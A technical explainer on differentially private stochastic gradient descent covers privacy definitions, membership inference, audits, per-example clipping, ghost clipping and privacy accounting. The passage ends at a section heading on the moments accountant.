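# Differentially private training of neural networks: DP-SGD, its known failures and their remedies

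## What differential privacy promises and what must be decided before training

Differentially private training puts a mathematical limit on what a model trained on sensitive data, such as medical records or typed messages, can reveal about any one record. For neural networks, the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) developed existing noisy forms of gradient descent into an algorithm that could train deep networks with a tolerable loss of privacy. Most private training still uses some version of this algorithm.

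A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start at random values. At each training step, the program takes a batch, a small random group of examples, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Training takes many such steps and often uses the same examples tens or hundreds of times (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021, *Adversary Instantiation*). Large networks also have spare capacity, and some of it ends up storing details of individual training examples, including details that do not improve accuracy.

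A model therefore tends to behave a little differently on its training records than on fresh ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used that difference to guess whether a given record was in a model's training data, which is called membership inference. They trained imitation models on records they knew, then used those models' outputs to teach another model to tell members from non-members. Against classifiers built by commercial services from 10,000 retail transaction records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, where random guessing would score 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it exceeded 70%. Those services are now outdated, but membership inference can do harm with any model trained on sensitive records. If a network predicts drug doses for one disease,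 knowing that a patient's record helped to train it can reveal that the patient has the disease.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006, in work on statistical databases. The version that DP-SGD satisfies has two parameters. Let M be a randomised algorithm (here, a whole training run), and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

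Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choice of starting parameters, batches and noise, while the data stay fixed. S can be any property of the output that an attacker might look for, such as "the model has a low loss on Alice's record". The factor e^ε limits how much more likely that property can become when one record changes. At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal (if δ is also zero), so the output cannot depend on the data and the model is useless. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The limit holds in both directions because D and D′ can trade places.

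The small number δ is slack added to the inequality. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to the field, distinguishes two ways an algorithm can use this slack. It could fail catastrophically, for instance by publishing each record outright with probability δ, so that an attacker would collect δn of the n records on average. Practitioners therefore set δ well below 1/n. The algorithm could also fail gracefully, meaning that the inequality breaks at the stated ε but still holds at a somewhat larger one. Gaussian noise, which DP-SGD uses, fails only gracefully.

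The inequality must hold for all pairs of datasets, including unrealistic ones, and it makes no assumption about what the attacker already knows. The attacker may have, or even have written, every other record in the dataset. Differential privacy is therefore a property of the training procedure, and nobody can establish it by inspecting one finished model.

Differential privacy compares a world with a person's record to a world without it, and does not protect anything that could be learned in both. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes this as giving each person roughly the privacy they would have had if their data had been removed. Shokri and colleagues illustrate the limits of this protection with a model that finds a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic disposition to some disease. Anyone could then infer something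 about a passer-by's genome, whether or not the passer-by contributed data. No setting of ε prevents this, and a model that did prevent it would have learned nothing about the population. Differential privacy also does not address whether people consented to the use of their data or who can read the raw files.

### Noise, composition and post-processing

To satisfy the definition, an algorithm needs enough randomness to cover the largest difference that one record could make. That largest difference is the sensitivity of the computation, written Δ below. For a sum of numbers that all lie between −1 and 1, adding or removing one number changes the result by at most 1, so Δ = 1. The Gaussian mechanism computes the true answer f(D) and adds noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σΔ:

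M(D) = f(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²).

σ is the noise multiplier. For ε below 1, a classical result shows that σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is sufficient for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7. Noise of that size would ruin a sum over ten people, but it moves an average over 10,000 people by only about 0.001, which is why private learning works better with large datasets.

The gradient of a single example has no size limit known in advance, so no fixed amount of noise is guaranteed to hide that example's effect on the sum. DP-SGD therefore sets a maximum length, the clipping norm C, and scales down any example's gradient that exceeds it.

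Two general properties extend the guarantee from a single noisy sum to a finished network. The first, composition, means that several private computations on the same data are still private when taken together, but with a weaker guarantee. In the simplest version, the values of ε and δ add: two computations with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ together satisfy ε = 2 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, even if the analyst designs the second after seeing the result of the first. Over thousands of training steps, simple addition gives a bound too loose to be useful. According to Nasr and colleagues, it yields values of ε far above 10,000 for accurate networks, while the privacy accountants that replaced it give values below 10 for the same runs.

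Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which means that any computation on a private output has the same privacy guarantee as long as it does not use the private data again. Once the gradients are private, so are the parameters computed from them, the model's predictions, and anything an attacker infers from either. The usual analysis of DP-SGD treats the full sequence of noisy gradients as the output, so a lab could publish every intermediate model under the same guarantee. Using the private data again to choose between two models, for example, would not be covered.

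### Which datasets count as neighbours

"Differ in one record" leaves two choices open, and both change what a given ε is worth.

One is adjacency, the rule for how the record may differ. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under zero-out adjacency, an empty record replaces it, so the datasets stay the same size. Under replace-one adjacency, any other record may replace it. Removing a record from the sum above changes it by at most 1, but replacing a −1 with a +1 changes it by 2. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat the first two rules as equivalent in practice and a replace-one guarantee as about twice as strong at the same ε. Abadi and colleagues use add-or-remove adjacency, with an image-label pair as the record, while Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use replace-one adjacency. Values of ε under these two definitions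 measure different quantities.

The other choice, which usually matters more, is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. Most DP-SGD software protects single training examples. Suppose a hospital trains on medical scans with an example-level guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and one patient contributed 50 of the scans. Removing that patient changes 50 records. A standard conversion turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. For this patient, ε becomes 50 and δ exceeds 10¹⁷. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the converted guarantee places no limit on how much the patient's scans can affect the trained model. For the patient's δ to be 10⁻⁶, the hospital would need an example-level δ of about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, and the patient's ε would still be 50.

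Ponomareva and colleagues consider a milder case, with at most 20 examples per person, where an example-level ε of 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level ε of 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. They conclude that it may be better to cap each person's contribution more tightly, or to use a training method that treats everything from one person as a single record. Duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way, so an image that appears ten times in the training set has only the protection of a group of ten.

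The unit of privacy is easy to overlook in text. A long corpus has no natural examples, so the software cuts it into sequences of fixed length and protects each sequence. An engineer who changes the length from 32 tokens (word fragments) to 128, perhaps only to improve the model, also changes what the guarantee covers. Published figures use a mix of these units. Google's Spanish next-word model for its Gboard keyboard had ε = 8.9 for everything on one device, under zero-out adjacency, while an academic project that trained the language model BERT reported ε = 5.36 for stretches of 128 tokens. The second ε is smaller, but its guarantee covers far less of any person's writing. In applications where only the labels are secret, engineers can use label-level privacy, which needs much less noise but leaves the rest of each example unprotected.

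### The attacker's reading of ε

A ratio of probabilities is hard to judge by itself. Statisticians have an equivalent reading in terms of an attacker who sees the output and must guess whether a certain record was in the data. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the record in which the attacker says "yes", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases without it in which the attacker says "yes" wrongly. Take S in the definition to be the set of outputs that lead to a "yes". The inequality becomes

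TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Applying it to the outputs that lead to a "no", with the datasets exchanged, gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, or after rearrangement

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

Both limits apply, so the lower one is the effective limit. An attacker who wants to claim with confidence that particular people's data was used in training needs few false positives, so 1% is a sensible false positive rate to examine. At that rate, with δ small enough to ignore, the limits are as follows.

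| ε | e^ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker does hardly better than blind guessing. But the formal limit at ε = 8, which is well within the range practitioners use, allows an attack that finds nearly every member of the training set, so the limit alone guarantees almost no protection.

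Part of this weakness comes from reporting only one (ε, δ) pair. A training run satisfies many such pairs, with ε falling as δ grows. The trade-off function captures them all by giving the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attacker can reach at each false positive rate. For perfect privacy, it is the straight line 1 − FPR. For a single (ε, δ) pair, it consists of the two limits above, joined at an angle. The curve for an actual DP-SGD run is smooth and can lie far above those limits.

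Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, show how much information can be lost when a privacy guarantee is reported as a single pair of ε and δ. For the settings of a published image classifier, a membership inference attack with a false positive rate of 10% can have a true positive rate of at most 61%, but the bound derived from ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone is 99.95%. They also show that comparing ε at different values of δ can rank mechanisms incorrectly. For example, a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Published comparisons often have this problem because δ is usually set according to the size of the dataset.

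Their remedy is to report a single number, μ, which identifies one curve in a family due to Dong and colleagues. A run is μ-Gaussian differentially private if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. For a group of records, μ is multiplied by the size of the group, so the patient with 50 scans would go from 0.5 to 25, which leaves no protection. The image classifier's 61% corresponds to a μ of about 1.6, which allows roughly 22% true positives at a 1% false positive rate, well above the 1% expected from blind guessing but far below 99.97%.

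Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, prefer to keep the familiar ε. They fix a false positive rate and find the ε that, with δ = 0, would limit the attacker as much as the full guarantee. For the 2020 US Census, the Census Bureau published ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At a 1% false positive rate, the underlying guarantee is equivalent to ε = 4.25, which is much lower than the published figure but still permits a true positive rate of about 70%. Terada and colleagues object to μ because it can misrank mechanisms whose noise is not Gaussian. This objection matters little for DP-SGD, since Gomez and colleagues found that the Gaussian curve matches the true one almost exactly.

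### Audits: the same inequality in reverse

If ε limits the attacker's success, then observed success puts a floor under ε. A privacy audit is an experiment that exploits this. The auditor chooses a canary, a record inserted on purpose, and runs the training procedure many times without it and many times with it. For each resulting model the auditor guesses whether the canary was there, typically by checking whether the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Rearranging the two limits gives

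ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)),

and the larger of the two is the result. For a user-level guarantee the canary is one person's entire contribution, and the arithmetic is identical.

Auditors cannot put the observed rates into these formulas directly, because one lucky hit and no false alarms would appear to prove that ε is infinite (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022, *Debugging Differential Privacy*). Instead, they compute Clopper-Pearson limits, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion, and insert the least favourable limit for each rate. They also have to fix the threshold beforehand or choose it on separate runs, because choosing it for its good result on the same data would invalidate the confidence level.

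For example, an auditor might test 1,000 runs without the canary and 1,000 with it, raise no false alarms, and detect the canary in 500 of the runs that contain it. With a 2.5% error probability allowed for each rate, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.37% and the true positive rate as low as 46.9%. The true positive rate would then be about 127 times the false positive rate, and the natural logarithm of that ratio gives a lower bound on ε of about 4.8, with 95% confidence. If the developers had claimed ε = 2, their proof or their code would be wrong.

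The number of runs limits how large an ε an audit of this kind can establish. Nasr and colleagues calculated that 1,000 runs cannot establish an ε above 5.60, even if every guess is right. An audit of this size therefore could never disprove a claim of ε = 8, however much the program leaks.

A low audit result is also weak evidence of safety, because a better attack might have found more. In one test on a small image classifier with a proven ε of 4, an attack using a randomly chosen image as the canary had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.31. Giving the attacker every power the proof allows for, including control over the dataset and the inserted gradients, raised the lower bound to the proven value. Researchers still dispute how much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 a realistic attacker could close.

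### Settling the numbers in advance

The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD can be calculated before training, whereas accuracy depends on how the run turns out. The developer chooses a target ε, a δ and a maximum number of steps, then uses them to calculate how much noise to add. Training past that maximum weakens the guarantee.

Ponomareva and colleagues suggest setting δ to 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of units of privacy. If the guarantee protects people, a million messages from 20,000 people give n = 20,000. Ponomareva and colleagues also propose three tiers for ε. An ε of up to 1 gives a strong formal guarantee, and one between 1 and 10 gives a reasonable guarantee for many applications. Above 10, the model needs other evidence of privacy, such as audits, before release. The tiers assume add-or-remove or zero-out adjacency, and they apply to user-level guarantees, or to example-level guarantees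 if each person contributed only one example. They therefore don't support an example-level ε of 8 on data with many records per person.

The boundary at 10 is a compromise with what large networks can tolerate, as its proponents admit. They argue that the usual proofs assume that the attacker sees every intermediate step, although most developers release only the final model, and that even very large values of ε have sharply reduced the extraction of training text in experiments. The table above is evidence against the boundary. The experiments also concern attackers who try to reconstruct a whole record from limited knowledge, which is far harder than determining whether a known record was used in training. A developer therefore has to decide which attacker matters before defending the larger values.

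The developer must also decide whether the guarantee will cover only the final training run or also the trial runs, tuning and statistics computed along the way. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of what a privacy label for differentially private systems should contain, the experts interviewed wanted the unit of privacy and the algorithm's hyperparameters disclosed alongside ε and δ.

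## How one DP-SGD training step works

The simplest way to make a network private would be to train it as usual and then add noise to the finished parameters. The noise would have to be large enough to hide the greatest distance that one training record could move the parameters. Researchers can calculate this distance for simple models such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex. A convex loss has a single valley, so two training runs that differ in one record end up close together. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016) protected convex models in this way.

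A deep network's loss has many local minima, and changing one training record could lead training to a different one. Nobody has a useful general bound on how much the trained model could change, and Abadi and colleagues argue that adding enough noise to the final parameters to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Within a single training step, however, a record affects the update only through its own gradient, whose size is easy to limit. Abadi and colleagues therefore add noise at every step.

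In 2013, Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate added noise to the updates of linear classifiers, whose loss function itself limits the length of the gradient. A year later, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta showed that choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss, which allowed more steps, and that the method is optimal for convex loss functions (Ponomareva and colleagues trace this history). Abadi and colleagues later extended the method to deep networks. They clipped the gradients, which have no natural limit there, and used the moments accountant to calculate the total privacy loss more tightly.

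### The algorithm

The developer fixes the learning rate η (which sets the length of each update), the noise multiplier σ, the clipping norm C, the sampling rate q and the number of steps. For a dataset of N records, the expected batch size is L = qN. Each step runs as follows.

1. Sample: include each record in the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss for each example i in the batch.
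3. Clip: replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by L.
7. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from the parameters.

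For example, a model might have two parameters and a batch of two examples, with C = 1. The first example's gradient is (3, 4), whose length is 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The second's is (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.2). With σ = 1, the noise might be (−0.5, 0.7), which makes the noisy sum (0.4, 1.9). Dividing by L = 2 gives (0.2, 0.95), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two parameters fall by 0.02 and 0.095. Ordinary training would have lowered them by 0.165 and 0.22.

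The noise distorts this update badly because the batch is tiny. In a batch of 600, the noise in each coordinate of the average would have a standard deviation of only 1/600.

Removing the first example changes the sum by (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and no example can change it by more than C. The sensitivity of the sum under add-or-remove adjacency is therefore C, and step 5 is the Gaussian mechanism. C does not affect ε, because the noise is proportional to C. *R+R* (Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe, 2024) points out that the learning rate and the network's architecture do not enter the calculation of ε either.

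Every coordinate needs noise, including those where the sum is zero. In a language model, for example, the table of word vectors has a row for each word, and only the rows for words in the batch receive gradients. Some optimisers save time by skipping the other rows. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that leaving those rows without noise voids the privacy guarantee. Anyone who saw the update could tell which words were in the batch.

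The divisor in step 6 is the expected batch size, which is the same whether or not a particular record was drawn. Dividing by the actual size would make the weight of every other gradient depend on that record, and some implementations have made this mistake. With a fixed divisor, every computation after the noise is added is post-processing. An optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts its steps using running averages of past gradients, therefore adds no privacy loss if it uses only the noisy gradients.

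### Why each gradient needs its own limit

Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the average gradient of the batch, which does not limit the influence of one example.

Suppose that 599 examples in a batch of 600 have the gradient (−0.5, 0) and Alice's has the gradient (1000, 0). The average is about (1.17, 0), and clipping it to norm C = 1 gives (1, 0). Without Alice's example, and still dividing by 600, the average is about (−0.5, 0), which needs no clipping. Her record therefore reverses the direction of the update and changes it by about 1.5. Clipping each gradient before averaging limits her effect on the average to 1/600.

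A developer could still make the clipped average private by adding enough noise, but the noise would have to be 1,200 times as large as with individual clipping. Two vectors of length at most C can be 2C apart, so the noise would have to mask a change of up to 2C in the average, rather than C/600.

### Choosing the clipping norm

Clipping can change the direction of the update as well as its length. Suppose nine examples have the gradient (−1, 0) and a tenth, which the model gets badly wrong, has the gradient (12, 0). The true average is (0.3, 0). At C = 1, the tenth gradient shrinks to (1, 0) and the average becomes (−0.8, 0), reversing the update's direction. Noise is equally likely to push in either direction and partly cancels over many steps, but this bias can recur at every step. A large C avoids the bias but adds more noise. If every gradient is shorter than 1, raising C from 1 to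 10 leaves the gradients unchanged and multiplies the noise by ten.

Abadi and colleagues recommended setting the clipping threshold C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. Later advice often favoured smaller values. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, got their best results with C so small that almost every gradient was clipped throughout training. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training without noise at several values of C and choosing the smallest one that lowers accuracy only slightly. All these methods use data, so applying them to the private records adds to the privacy loss.

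Comparisons of C are also easy to misread, because its effect depends on the learning rate. If every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling the learning rate produces the same update, including the noise. Morsbach and colleagues tested 3,822 combinations of settings across six datasets, six network designs and three privacy levels, and confirmed that C and the learning rate interact. An experiment that varies C at a fixed learning rate therefore partly measures the effect of step size.

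Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. They used a private version of Adam to fine-tune about 1% of the parameters of image classifiers pretrained on public images. On SUN397, a set of about 87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, the best C was larger under strong privacy than under weak privacy, and larger for a small pretrained model than for a more capable one.

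Existing theory had predicted the opposite, with the best C shrinking as the noise grows. To explain the conflict, Rehn and colleagues derived the C that brings the noisy sum for one batch as close as possible to the true sum, measured by mean squared error:

C* = (N · G) / (N · N + σ²d).

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, G is the sum of all gradients longer than C*, and N is the sum of the same gradients after each has been scaled to length 1. The formula is easiest to read when k gradients exceed the limit and all have the same direction and the same length g. It then becomes

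C* = g · k² / (k² + σ²d).

With k = 1,000 and d = 10,000, the best C is 0.8g at σ = 5 and 0.5g at σ = 10, so more noise requires a smaller C if the gradients stay the same. But a model trained with more noise learns less and makes larger errors, which changes its gradients. Rehn and colleagues found that gradients at the end of training were much longer at small ε. In the example, if g grew by more than 60%, the best C would increase even though the noise had doubled. The formula describes the error of a single step, not the accuracy of the finished model, so it makes their result plausible but doesn't prove that it holds elsewhere.

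The choice of C also affects how much the model learns from each example. Hard examples have large gradients, so they lose most of their weight when C is small. In the most difficult setting on SUN397, lowering C from 1 to 0.1 slightly raised accuracy on the easy classes and sharply lowered it on the hard ones. Raising C to 42 slightly lowered accuracy on the easy classes and considerably improved it on the hardest.

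Tuning C gave a modest overall gain in accuracy. Rehn and colleagues compared a tuned C with automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to nearly the same length and so acts like a very small C. On SUN397 at ε = 0.5, accuracy averaged over the classes was 43.0% with a tuned C and 40.3% with automatic clipping. At ε = 8, it was 66.0% and 65.0%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, an easier image dataset with 100 balanced classes, the difference never exceeded half a percentage point.

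These results are stronger evidence against using one small C everywhere than against the median rule of 2016. The median rises when gradients grow, so it moves in the right direction under strong privacy, but it ignores how long the longest gradients are. Strong privacy often splits the examples into an easy group with short gradients and a hard group with long ones. If the easy group is the majority, a limit at the median clips the hard group severely. A developer who changes ε or the pretrained model should therefore tune C again, although Rehn and colleagues tested only the fine-tuning of image models.

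### What the 2016 experiments achieved

Before 2016, private neural networks had either very weak guarantees or none that covered the whole model. Abadi and colleagues calculated that Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov's earlier system for distributed training had a total ε of several thousand per participant on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The figures in the table below all use δ = 10⁻⁵.

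| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 95% | – | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 67% | 70% | 73% | about 80% |

For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the program first compressed each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers. It chose the compression through a noisy analysis of the training data, which used some of the privacy budget. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units then classified the compressed images. The expected batch size was 600, the clipping norm was 4 for each layer, and σ was 8, 4 or 2 for the three privacy levels.

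At σ = 4, the noise in the averaged gradient had a typical length of about 7, since the network has some 70,000 parameters and each received noise with a standard deviation of 16/600. The average of the clipped gradients could have a length of at most 5.7 across the two layers. The noise was therefore longer than the signal at every step, but the network still reached 95% accuracy because the noise points in a new random direction each time, while the gradients keep moving the weights towards lower loss. Widening the hidden layer did not reduce accuracy, even though a wider network receives more noise in total.

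With DP-SGD, accuracy on the training images stayed close to accuracy on the test images, whereas in ordinary training the gap widened over time. This fits the method's purpose, because a model that depends little on any single record can memorise little about it.

On CIFAR-10, Abadi and colleagues reached 73% accuracy at ε = 8, but they trained only part of the network privately. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, followed by fully connected layers. They first trained the whole network on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public, then froze the convolutional layers and trained only later layers on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. The guarantee therefore does not cover the CIFAR-100 images. Without privacy, the same design reached 80% with frozen convolutional layers and about 86% when trained in full. Of the 13-point drop from 86% to 73%, about 6 points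 come from freezing those layers and 7 from private training. Later methods did much better on CIFAR-10, but the experiments showed that a deep network could work with a single-digit ε.

### The cost of separate gradients

The convolutional layers stayed frozen partly because the software could not efficiently compute their gradients for each example separately. Ordinary training needs only the total gradient for the batch, which a graphics processor calculates in a few large matrix multiplications without storing the individual gradients in memory.

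The simplest form of DP-SGD stores a full gradient for every example, so memory grows with the batch size times the number of parameters (*Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, 2026). For 1,000 examples and 100 million parameters, at four bytes per number, the gradients take up 400 gigabytes. Processing examples one at a time saves memory but doesn't use the processor's ability to work in parallel. Early TensorFlow implementations could be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, according to Ponomareva and colleagues, but better compilers later cut the slowdown to a factor of about 1.5 or less.

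If the per-example gradients for a whole batch do not fit in memory, the program can split the batch into smaller parts. It clips each gradient in a part, adds the results to a running sum, and adds noise once after the last part. This gives the same update as processing the whole batch at once, but it does not help if the model is so large that even a few per-example gradients exceed the memory.

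Ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues introduced, avoids storing a separate gradient for each example. Clipping needs only the length of each gradient, which the program can find from quantities that ordinary training already computes. In a fully connected layer, let a be the layer's input for one example and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the table of all products of an entry of b with an entry of a, and its length is ‖a‖ · ‖b‖. For example, if a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), the table contains 3, 6, 4 and 8. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 11.2, which equals ‖a‖ · ‖b‖ = √5 × 5.

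Ian Goodfellow described this shortcut in 2015. Text complicates it, because the same layer processes every token in a sequence and the gradients for all T tokens add up. Li and colleagues showed that the squared length is then

Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(bₛ · bₜ),

where s and t each run over the tokens. The program needs two T × T tables of products and never builds the gradient. For 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each table has about 262,000 entries, while the gradient has 16.8 million. The saving shrinks with longer texts and disappears at around 3,000 tokens for a layer of this size.

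For each example i, the program adds the squared gradient lengths over all layers to get ‖gᵢ‖², then calculates the weight cᵢ = min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). It runs the gradient calculation a second time on the weighted loss Σ cᵢ · lossᵢ, treating the weights as constants. The result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients, to which the program then adds noise.

Li and colleagues found that ghost clipping needed about a third of the memory used by *Opacus* (2021), a widely used library that stores each example's gradient separately. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, Opacus could not process even one example at a time with GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, while ghost clipping could. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extended the method to convolutional layers. A later technique, book-keeping, removes the second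 gradient calculation and runs nearly as fast as ordinary training, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025).

Adding up the squared lengths is correct only if each layer has its own parameters. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) examines this assumption. Many language models use one table of word vectors both to represent the input and to predict the next word. If each use contributes the same gradient of length 1, the true gradient has length 2, but taking the square root of the summed squares gives only 1.41. The program would then clip too little, and the noise would be too small for the stated privacy guarantee. *DPFormer* (2023) includes a version of ghost clipping that computes the correct length for shared word vectors.

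### Why batch normalization does not fit

DP-SGD assumes that each example affects the step only through its own gradient. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, breaks this assumption. For each feature inside the network, it subtracts the batch mean from every example's value and divides the result by the batch standard deviation.

Suppose three examples have the values 1, 2 and 3 for some feature. Batch normalization turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If Alice's example joins the batch with the value 10, they become −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28 instead, so their gradients change. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but in a batch of 600, Alice's example could shift each of the other 599 gradients by up to 2C. Her own gradient contributes at most C, so the worst-case change in the sum is 1,199C, while the noise is calibrated for a change of at most C.

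A second leak occurs when the model is released. The release includes the layer's running averages of the means and variances, which are used for prediction and are computed from the training data without added noise.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe two ways to keep batch normalization. The developer can calculate its statistics from public data, or can clip and noise them separately and include the resulting privacy loss in the total ε. Replacing the layer is usually simpler. Layer normalization and group normalization calculate their statistics within a single example, so they don't affect the gradients of other examples and need no change to the privacy analysis. Opacus rejects networks that contain batch normalization because it makes each example's gradient depend on other examples. Loss functions that compare pairs of examples, which are common in systems that learn to rank or match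 images, create the same dependence, and changing the normalization layer does not remove it.

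## Calculating the privacy cost of a training run

DP-SGD uses the same records repeatedly. At a sampling rate of 0.01, a run of 10,000 steps amounts to 100 epochs, or passes over the data. Each record enters about 100 batches and slightly affects the noisy sum computed from each. The privacy accountant has to bound what an attacker could learn by combining all the sums. If the bound is loose, the developer has to compensate with more noise or fewer steps. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) reports that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget.

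### Why random batches cost less

Suppose a single step would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if a certain record were sure to be in the batch. Let p be the probability that the noisy sum lands in some set S when the record is not in the batch. When the record is in the batch, that probability is at most e^ε · p + δ. The record enters with probability q, so the overall probability is at most

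(1 − q) · p + q · (e^ε · p + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · p + qδ.

If each record enters the batch independently with probability q, a training step has a stronger privacy guarantee than it would if it used every record. This is called amplification by sampling. A step that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the records in its batch has a smaller ε for the whole dataset, equal to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), and a smaller δ, equal to qδ. Both shrink because, when a record is left out of the batch, the step's output has the same distribution as if the record were missing from the dataset.

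At q = 0.01, sampling reduces an ε of 1 to about 0.017. When ε is much smaller than 1, the result is close to qε, a hundredth of the original value. An ε of 8 falls only to 3.4, because e^8 is so large that even a 1% chance of being in the batch matters. Sampling therefore helps most when each step is already fairly noisy. The reduction holds only if nobody learns which batches contained the record and the program draws its batches in the way the proof assumes.

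### From adding up ε to tracking the privacy loss

Even with amplification, simple composition gives a poor privacy bound over thousands of steps. If each of 10,000 steps has ε = 0.01, the total ε is 100.

In 2010, Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better rule, known as strong or advanced composition. For T steps that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, and any δ′ above zero, the total ε is

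ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1),

and the total δ is Tδ + δ′. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the same 10,000 steps now have a total ε of 5.8. The rule works because simple composition assumes the worst outcome at every step, whereas the actual evidence about a record fluctuates. Some noisy sums make its presence look more likely and others less likely, so the evidence partly cancels, and its spread grows with √T rather than T.

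Strong composition still discards information because it describes each step by a single (ε, δ) pair. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that one pair doesn't fully describe how Gaussian noise behaves.

The alternative is to follow the evidence itself. For an output o, the privacy loss is

loss(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities for continuous outputs. Since o is random, the loss is a random variable. If the chance that it exceeds ε is at most δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

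In DP-SGD, only the component of the noisy sum along the extra record's gradient matters, so the problem is one-dimensional. With C = 1, this component is centred on 1 if the record is in the batch and on 0 if it is not. Without sampling, the privacy loss of an output o is (2o − 1)/(2σ²). At σ = 4, an output of 9 has a loss of 0.53, and an output of −3 has a loss of −0.22, which is evidence that the record is absent. With a sampling probability of q = 0.01, the two losses shrink to 0.007 and −0.002, because the record is probably not in the batch even if it is in the dataset.

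### The moments accountant

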